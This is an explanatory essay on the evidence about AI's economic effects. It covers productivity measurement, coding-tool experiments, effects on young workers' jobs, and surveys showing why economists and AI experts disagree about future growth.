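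Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and the firm then assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units for the same number of hours, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The following year, all 100 employees work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent, although the firm is only 15 percent more productive than at the start. Measured productivity first understates the firm's progress and then overstates it, forming a J-shaped curve on a graph.

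Furman sees firms at every stage of the curve. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet gained from it. Most have hardly started, and perhaps a tenth have already made large gains.

The J-curve can be hard to test with overall productivity data, because its supporters can explain weak productivity as the dip and strong productivity as the recovery. Data on individual firms could refute it. Under the theory, firms that reorganize heavily should at first fall behind similar firms, then overtake them within a few years. If firms that reorganized heavily in 2024 were still no more productive than their peers by the end of the decade, that would count against the theory. The theory would also fail if firms spent very little time on reorganization, because a small unmeasured investment can't hide a large productivity gain.

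For the economy as a whole, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest watching whether productivity in industries more exposed to AI, such as finance, pulls further ahead of productivity in industries such as construction. The size of the gap alone would prove little, since it may have other causes. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends have been fairly steady, so AI has not clearly changed them.

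### Building data centers and using them

Investment in AI can raise economic growth before AI makes any other business more productive, because building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman thinks AI has so far affected the economy mainly by adding to demand for construction, equipment and workers.

Imports reduce the amount that AI investment adds to GDP. If a company spends $1 billion on a data center, including $600 million on imported chips, American GDP rises by only $400 million. Soto and colleagues estimated the combined contribution of software, data centers, power plants and computers, minus imports. It was substantial from 2025 to early 2026 but varied widely between quarters, because a surge in imported equipment offset much of the spending in some quarters.

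The boom also depends increasingly on borrowed money. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reports that the major AI companies paid for almost all their investment from their own earnings until late 2025. Their spending then began to exceed the cash from their operations, and they raised over $100 billion in new debt. They have also committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in future lease payments. If lenders lost confidence, construction could fall sharply and reduce GDP growth, even while AI continued to make its users more productive. GDP growth could therefore be a misleading measure of whether AI works, both during the boom and after it.

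### Experiments with programmers and consultants

Experiments avoid this confusion by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. The early experiments used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel found gains of 14 to 56 percent. In a larger set of trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that programmers with access to a coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks.

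The results depend heavily on the task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked faster and better on most tasks, but on one the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

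METR's 2025 trial became the best-known evidence against AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, but the tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI. Frey attributes the slowdown largely to the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, and checking and correcting the output.

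That result comes from the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured remains more relevant, because many surveys still ask people how much time they think AI saves them.

METR started a second, larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18 percent less time with AI than without it, and new recruits needed about 4 percent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

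METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI cuts the total time by 25 percent, from 10 hours to 7.5. If the developer holds back four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured drop is about 8 percent, from 6 hours to 5.5. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

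METR later tried to avoid the selection problem by examining records of coding sessions by seven of its own staff. It estimated that AI made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but treated these figures as upper limits because people often give an agent work they would otherwise have skipped. An agent that writes a program in ten minutes saves a day of work only if someone would otherwise have spent a day writing it.

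### Why large gains on tasks become small gains in the totals

A real time saving on some tasks produces a much smaller gain in the national figures. Suppose AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 30 percent, and these tasks fill a fifth of an employee's week. The employee saves 6 percent of the week. If checking the AI's work uses up a third of that time, 4 percent remains. If 40 percent of the staff work this way, the firm saves 1.6 percent of its hours. If they use half of that time to produce more, output rises by only 0.8 percent, though none of these assumptions is extreme.

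Frey calls the time people spend checking AI output a "verification tax". It is highest where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with citations an AI had made up. The firm's own review had missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them. This tax should fall as AI becomes more reliable, but a firm needs good evidence of that before it can safely check less.

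Weak links elsewhere in a firm can also limit its output, as Soto and colleagues point out, and many people don't use AI where it could help. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated that models could considerably speed up at least half of a worker's tasks in 47 percent of American occupations. But people made little use of Claude for 79 percent of the tasks with large potential time savings. Apart from inherent limits such as the need for physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' closed software systems. The estimates come from simulated workers, and people may use other chatbots for some of these tasks, so the size of the gap between potential and actual use is uncertain.

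Surveys of executives fit this picture. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. In a separate survey of American firms, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives did report gains, but the researchers measured smaller ones. The executives may be overestimating AI's benefits, as the developers in METR's study did, or the extra output may not yet appear in the accounts.

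Official statistics could miss some gains. Statisticians often estimate service firms' output from their revenue. If a law firm uses AI to write contracts and charges half as much for each, its revenue may fall even though it writes more of them. Unless the price statistics capture the lower price, the firm will appear to have become less productive.

### Are young workers losing out?

Overall employment shows no sign of mass replacement by AI. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in July 2026 and had stayed near that level since late 2024. Employers were adding few jobs, but the labor force had also hardly grown in 2025 (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*), so weak job growth may partly reflect a shortage of new workers.

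The strongest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analyzed monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. The first version, from August 2025, found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. The November version put the decline at 16 percent. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable.

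The relative decline of 16 percent compares the change in employment in exposed occupations with the change in others, and isn't the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment fell from 100 to 94 in exposed occupations while it rose from 100 to 112 in others, the relative decline would be 1 − 94/112, or about 16 percent.

To rule out other causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales, and got similar results when they left out technology companies. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. But the researchers inferred AI's effect from workers' occupations and had no data on whether their employers used AI.

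In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. AI users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

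Differences in timing and age groups help reconcile the two studies. The Danish data end in 2024, while the American data run to September 2025, when AI was more capable. An average over all ages can also hide a fall in employment among the youngest workers. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation, a 13 percent drop in their employment would reduce the total by only about 1 percent. The Danish result is strong evidence against large early effects on the typical exposed worker, but weaker evidence about new graduates in 2026.

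Critics of the American study point to older trends. According to the technology news site Slashdot, Will Raderman of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that recent graduates' unemployment has been worsening since the 2010s. He adds that young people's employment has grown in many occupations with moderate or high exposure to AI. A long-term trend could explain why graduates struggle in general, but it doesn't easily explain why young people in the most exposed occupations would do worse than others at the same firm.

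Later evidence is mixed. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has had some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. But Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, cites a Financial Times report on nearly 22,000 American companies, in which those investing most in AI increased entry-level employment by 12 percent. Companies that are growing anyway have more money for both AI and new staff, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, warns against inferring causation from such correlations, because firms adopt AI where they expect it to pay off most.

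Brynjolfsson does not expect mass unemployment. In August 2026 he said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), though he expected AI to affect entry-level jobs.

Soto and colleagues report early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Layoff statistics would not capture this effect because they exclude graduates who were never hired. Slower hiring could also hurt employers later. Frey warns that firms that train fewer junior lawyers and analysts will eventually lack the experts they need to check AI's work.

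## A 2026 survey of economists and AI experts

American data can't yet show whose forecast of AI's economic effects is right. In Cunningham's compendium of published forecasts, most economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. Cunningham concluded that the two groups disagreed "about the AI, not about the economics".

In March 2026, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues tested this explanation in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They reached the opposite conclusion, though their result depends partly on how they measured disagreement.

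### What the published forecasts have in common

Each forecast in the collection combines an assumption about what AI will be able to do with a theory of how the economy will respond. Anton Korinek's work is good evidence for Cunningham's explanation, because he got a much higher growth figure when he assumed more powerful AI. AI adds about 2.8 percentage points to annual growth in his forecast with Baily and Brynjolfsson, while growth reaches 18 percent in his scenario with Suh, which assumes that AI can do all human work within 20 years.

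The agreement among other economists is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them did nearly the same calculation. A team at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe and kept three of his four inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also uses his estimate that AI can profitably do 23 percent of exposed tasks. If that estimate is too low, all three forecasts are too low.

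The top of the range is also doubtful. The 30-point estimate comes from the GATE model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

### Three versions of 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, from October 2025 to February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy. To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy, the researchers described three levels of AI progress and asked everyone what would happen to the economy under each. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts were paid $100 an hour.

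The table gives examples of what AI can do by the end of 2030 in each scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Any freelance job at least as well as the best person |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
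| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Office work | Clear tasks of up to an hour | Projects lasting several days | Running a company as well as a very good chief executive |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do housework anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

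An AI ability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person's, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The other groups gave similar estimates, with the rapid scenario at between 13 and 18 percent.

These are the chances that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario as the closest match. The survey had no scenario with less progress than "slow", so someone who expected AI to stall also had to choose "slow".

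### Growth forecasts

This table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, first based on what its members expect from AI and then assuming rapid AI progress.

| | To 2030, expected | To 2030, rapid AI | To 2050, expected | To 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
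| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Each figure is an average over the five years up to the start of 2030 or 2050. The economists' 2.5 percent is higher than most comparable forecasts, even though it looks like ordinary growth. Eight of nine forecasts from governments and private organizations were 1.9 to 2.1 percent for the years to 2030, and two long-term forecasts were 1.3 and 1.6 percent for the late 2040s. If AI explains the difference, the economists expect it to add about half a percentage point to annual growth at first and about one point later, which is within the range Cunningham found for economists.

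If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect growth close to the 1951 to 1973 average of about 4 percent. That would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050 than in their main forecast. This is a big change, but every group's median forecast is far below explosive growth. The economists mostly cited slow adoption and bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy as their reasons.

This is partly because the economists expect fewer people to work. In early 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The economists expect this share to fall to 55.0 percent by 2050 under rapid progress and 59.2 percent under slow progress. The 4.2-point difference equals about 11 million of today's 270 million adults. They also expect labor productivity to grow by 4 percent a year in the rapid scenario, half a point faster than GDP.

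The median forecasts are also very uncertain. The median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress is 1 to 7 percent.

### How to split up a disagreement

Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its effects. They measured variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

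Suppose there are two forecasters, Ann and Ben, and two scenarios, rapid AI and slower AI. Both think growth would be about 4 percent with rapid AI and 2 percent with slower AI, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each case. But Ann thinks rapid AI has a 10 percent chance, and Ben thinks 50 percent. Each is 20 percentage points from their average of 30 percent, and the two scenarios differ by 2 points of growth, so their disagreement about AI contributes 0.2² × 2² = 0.16 to the variance.

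Now suppose Ann and Ben both give rapid AI a 30 percent chance, but Ann thinks it would bring 3 percent growth and Ben thinks 5 percent. Each is 1 point from their average of 4 percent, and this matters only if rapid AI arrives, so their disagreement about its effects contributes 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 to the variance. The rest of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

| Share of the variance | Ann and Ben disagree about AI | Ann and Ben disagree about its effects | Economists in the survey, growth to 2030 |
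|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 54.3% | 46.7% | 78.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 37.0% | 39.3% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 0% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 8.7% | 0% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.3 percent. For growth to 2050, the figures are 19.4 and 0.3 percent, and the AI experts' forecasts show the same pattern.

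### Does this refute Cunningham?

The 0.3 percent is small partly because the economists expect rapid AI to raise growth by only about 1 percentage point. As the example shows, the calculation multiplies disagreement about AI by the square of that increase. If every economist expected an increase of 10 points and nothing else changed, the same disagreement about AI would count 100 times as much and would exceed their disagreement about effects.

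But that criticism doesn't make Cunningham's explanation right. Expecting only 1 extra percentage point of growth from AI that outperforms people at most tasks is itself a belief about economics, and many AI insiders don't share it.

Karger and colleagues also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they asked for full ranges only in the rapid one. Their analysis therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. This probably makes little difference, because the economists' median growth forecasts to 2030 for these two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart. A rough calculation from that gap suggests that disagreement between slow and moderate progress accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 16.1 percent.

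The dates are a bigger problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers only the years up to the start of 2030. Someone could expect very fast growth once AI reached the rapid scenario and still forecast modest growth for the years before it. The forecasts to 2050 avoid this problem, but the scenarios don't specify what AI will be able to do by then. An AI expert might assume 20 more years of rapid progress, while an economist might assume that progress slows after 2030. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they disagree about AI, but the calculation would count the difference as a disagreement about economics.

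The survey provides good evidence that agreeing about AI in 2030 would not end the dispute over growth. This fits Coey's view that economists take weak links more seriously than AI researchers do. But the survey can't show how much of the gap between a typical economist and the most optimistic AI insiders comes from disagreement about economics. In a better test, respondents would forecast growth in the late 2040s given a description of what AI can do throughout those years.

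### Who is missing from the survey

The survey includes very few of the most optimistic insiders. The researchers sent roughly 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies and received 27 usable responses. Cunningham was trying to explain why some people expect AI to add 3 to 30 percentage points to growth, while the median AI expert in the survey expects total growth of 3 percent in the late 2040s. Still, the AI experts' forecasts under rapid progress varied widely. Their median was 5.3 percent, but a quarter expected growth of at least 10 percent and another quarter expected no more than about 3 percent.

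The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121, or 2.5 percent. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of economist, counting some almost 13 times as much as others. The weighting lowered the survey's most quoted number, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress, from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

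Weighting can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure. People who already expect AI to transform the economy may be more willing to spend eight hours thinking about it, or less willing because they are busy building AI. The superforecasters' results are somewhat reassuring, because 38 of the 54 invited took part and their forecasts were close to the economists'.

The online form also showed respondents a chart of past GDP growth, which has averaged about 2.4 percent in recent years. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the chart may have pulled the forecasts toward the historical average. Everyone saw the same chart, so it doesn't explain why the AI experts gave higher forecasts than the economists, but it could have made all the groups too cautious. Hiding the chart from half of the respondents would have shown how much it affected the forecasts.

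The researchers capped growth at 10 percent a year in the variance calculation so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the result. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the table. But some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, so the cap removes information about the explosive growth that makes the wider dispute so important.

The scenarios are also broad. Rapid progress includes robots that can work in any home or factory, which would remove many of the weak links that economists worry about. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. If economists did this more often than AI experts, the two groups were forecasting the effects of different technologies. The researchers think this had a limited effect because respondents understood the scenarios similarly enough.

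### How close is AI to the 2030 scenarios?

In December 2026, four years before the date in the scenarios, AI has already passed the slow scenario in some areas.

Software is the clearest case, and progress there is probably between the slow and moderate scenarios. By METR's measure, GPT-6 Astra can complete week-long tasks, well beyond the slow scenario's one-day jobs, but that measure only requires success half the time. The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all jobs of up to five days as reliably as a professional, and agents still fail most SWE-CoWork tasks.

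Research is more uneven. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which no longer describes mathematics well after the Riemann proof and the other results of 2026. Similar progress in every field would resemble the rapid scenario. But the scenarios also require advances in areas such as energy storage and medicine, where researchers must run physical experiments.

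Office work is harder to match to a scenario. Agents can do many well-defined tasks that take a person more than an hour, which goes beyond the slow scenario. However, none of the models in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so it is too early to say that AI can reliably manage projects lasting several days.

Robots are furthest behind. The 2025 robots that made espresso and moved unfamiliar objects were close to the slow scenario at best, and far from a robot that can load the dishwasher in any American home. AI's progress in writing novels is difficult to compare with the scenarios because the literary standards depend on human judges.

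The 14 percent probability that economists gave the rapid scenario may therefore be too low for cognitive work, though it's easier to defend for robots. Raising it to 50 percent would add only about 0.4 percentage points to their average growth forecast, because they expect rapid progress to increase growth by about 1 point.

Adoption may be a better test of their economics. The economists expected people to use generative AI for 10.1 percent of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024. Bick and colleagues estimated from their survey that the share had already reached 5.7 percent in August 2025. If it kept rising by the same amount each year, it would pass 10 percent in 2027. Estimates of hours vary between surveys, but this is an early sign that AI may be spreading faster than the economists expected.

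*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 commentary, makes a similar argument from revenue. It puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI to take a very long time to transform the economy, because AI's current momentum would have to slow dramatically for them to be right. But rapid revenue growth doesn't refute a forecast of 3.5 percent economic growth, since that forecast already assumes AI far better than today's.

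### Later forecasts from a larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, also questions a separate group of experts about once a month. In the group's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. AI met that condition 14 years before the deadline, though this alone doesn't make the 60 percent forecast wrong.

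The panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the original survey. But the two groups' growth forecasts were similar. Under rapid progress, the panel's economists expected 3.0 percent growth to 2030 and 4.0 percent to 2050, compared with 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the original. The panel contained different people, so the higher probability doesn't prove that economists changed their minds about AI. The results still fit the finding that economists' growth forecasts depend little on how likely they think rapid progress is.

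The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys covered AGI timelines, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and catastrophes and cybercrime, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute returned to economic growth in a survey from June 16 to July 7, 2026, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5 percent in advanced economies in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent.

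The increase from 3.5 to 5 percent is not evidence that expectations rose much between February and July. The first figure comes from economists, who made up less than a quarter of the panel's experts in February. That month, the panel's experts as a whole had already forecast 5 percent for the United States in the late 2040s under rapid progress. The summer question covered all advanced economies, so the two 5 percent forecasts aren't perfectly comparable.

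The same experts expected developing countries to gain less. Those economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025. Even with rapid AI progress, the median forecast for their growth in 2050 was close to 6 percent, about the rate they achieved in the 2000s. Some experts worried that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty.

GDP could also miss part of what people gain from AI, because many people pay nothing for a chatbot or only a small subscription, and GDP doesn't include the value they get beyond what they pay. The panel's median expert predicted that American chatbot users would, on average, need to receive about $450 a month to give up AI in 2026, and $1,500 a month by 2030 if progress is rapid. A few heavy users account for much of that average.

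## How training, employers and starting beliefs shape the two disputes

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI experts. Both groups thought rapid AI progress was about equally likely, but the AI experts expected it to raise economic growth more. This may be because the two professions teach people to trust different evidence. But Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

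### What each group looks at

This table describes tendencies among the people in the two disputes, with one person in each group who doesn't fit.

| Group | Evidence it tends to find decisive | What it compares AI with | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Errors on problems unlike the training data | Children and adults learning something new | Geoffrey Hinton, who studied psychology first |
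| Deep learning and reinforcement learning researchers | Whether a method keeps improving with more data and computing power | Earlier AI systems | Richard Sutton, who compares AI with squirrels |
| Growth and labor economists | Output, jobs and the tasks that stay slow | Electricity and computers | Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18 percent growth |
| AI company staff | What the newest models do in their own work | Last year's models | Yann LeCun, who dismissed LLMs while at Meta |
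| Superforecasters | How often similar things have happened before | Past technologies and past predictions | Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* |

Cognitive scientists have disagreed about neural networks for as long as Marcus has been criticizing them. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked networks that came largely from other psychologists, notably David Rumelhart and James McClelland. Brenden Lake, also a cognitive scientist, helped show that networks failed to recombine words and later helped find a way to train them to do it.

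Among deep learning researchers, the clearest split is between LeCun and Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio. Hinton thinks a network has to understand a text to predict its next word well. In 2023 he guessed, without much confidence, that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. LeCun looked at the same models and concluded that they would never reach human intelligence. Their employers don't explain the disagreement, since LeCun was criticizing LLMs while Meta, his employer, was building them, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

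Acemoglu and Korinek disagree just as sharply, although both use models in which machines take over tasks from people. Acemoglu assumes that AI can profitably do less than 5 percent of the economy's work within ten years, while in Korinek's boldest scenarios that share rises to 100 percent. As Coey says, economists usually take weak links more seriously than AI researchers do, but Charles Jones co-wrote both the best-known paper on weak links and the Anthropic scenario with 15 percent growth.

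Economists' attitudes toward AI have also changed. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (Wang and Ge, 2026) analyzed 1.25 million posts on an anonymous forum for economists. Posts related to AI research were less open in tone than others, but they have become more open and curious over time, and the tone shifted notably around 2018. Anonymous posters aren't a fair sample of the profession, and being curious about AI as a research topic doesn't mean expecting it to transform the economy.

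### What AI researchers tell surveys

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one way of reaching AGI, so someone who expected a new training method to produce it by 2030 would also have answered "unlikely". The result therefore doesn't show that most AI researchers think AGI is far away, although people often cite it as evidence of this.

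The largest survey on timing dates from 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the 50 percent date had been 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and its release may have moved the forecast by 13 years. Grace and colleagues caution that experts on AI may have no special skill at forecasting.

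Few surveys compare AI company staff directly with academics. The best evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Nearly all were willing to discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate, as the natural result of automating AI research. The academics were more skeptical that progress would be explosive.

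Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 14 percent took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Academics who had never taken the idea seriously enough to write about it had little chance of being included, so a random sample might show a wider gap between companies and universities.

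Even a reliable gap would not prove that working at an AI company changes people's minds. Someone who expects AGI within five years has a strong reason to join a company building it, and someone who finds the idea silly has a reason to stay at a university. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people for forecasts before they change jobs and again a year or two later.

Surveys of what researchers want can mislead readers about what researchers expect. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) described, four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent wanted to push ahead. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favor speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping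 work on the most advanced AI. Many people want a slowdown because they expect AI to become very powerful, so support for one doesn't show that researchers doubt the technology.

### How the wording changes the forecast

The survey by Grace and colleagues contains a contradiction. Its respondents gave a 50 percent chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines outperforming people at every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of nurses and judges, while "task" made them think of translating a page. Whatever the reason, a gap this large means neither date is a reliable guide to what researchers believe.

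Researchers who run such surveys also have to choose how to analyse the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and researchers then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent. The mean is 40 percent but the median is 20 percent, so the headline date depends on which one researchers use.

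Definitions matter on forecasting websites too. Between 2020 and early 2026, the typical forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. Metaculus needs a definition that someone can check, and the one it uses is easier to meet than many others. The direction of the change is more informative than the date, because forecasts moved earlier under several different definitions.

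Statements about growth can be just as unclear. Moll and Imas quote an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in ten years require only about 15 percent a year. They also suspect that people would give lower forecasts if asked how much richer society will be in 15 years instead of how fast the economy will grow.

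### A tournament that changed few minds

A long discussion should bring the two sides closer if they disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. For one question, participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. They had to explain their reasoning and could read each other's arguments. They could also win rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which encouraged them to understand the other side.

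| Median chance of 15 percent growth in some year before 2100 | Before the discussion | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

The AI experts' median began five times as high as the superforecasters' and ended ten times as high. The participants had dozens of other questions to answer, so they may not have thought about this one for long. The institute therefore ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months on the other side's arguments and had to summarize them to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

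The economist Matt Clancy has seen the same thing in public debates. He and Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023, and he finds that people still repeat the same points about bottlenecks, adoption and the limits of intelligence. In the 2026 Asterisk essay, he concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people fall back on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

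### Why weak evidence leaves both sides apart

Bayes' rule shows how two reasonable people can accept the same evidence and still disagree. It says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a superforecaster gives 15 percent growth a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and an AI expert gives it a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Both then learn something that is twice as likely if such growth is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying their odds by this ratio of 2 gives 2 to 19 for the superforecaster and 2 to 3 for the expert, or 9.5 and 40 percent.

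| Likelihood ratio | Superforecaster, starting at 5% | AI expert, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 51% | 87% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |

Weak evidence moves both people in the same direction but widens the gap between their estimates from 20 to about 30 percentage points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would bring them fairly close together, but nobody has produced evidence that strong about growth.

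People can also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. An economist might consider this speed-up almost certain before an explosion in growth, but also give it a 50 percent chance if growth stays normal, because weak links would keep faster AI research from spreading through the economy. The speed-up would then be about twice as likely with an explosion as without one. Someone who considers it very unlikely without an explosion would use a much higher ratio.

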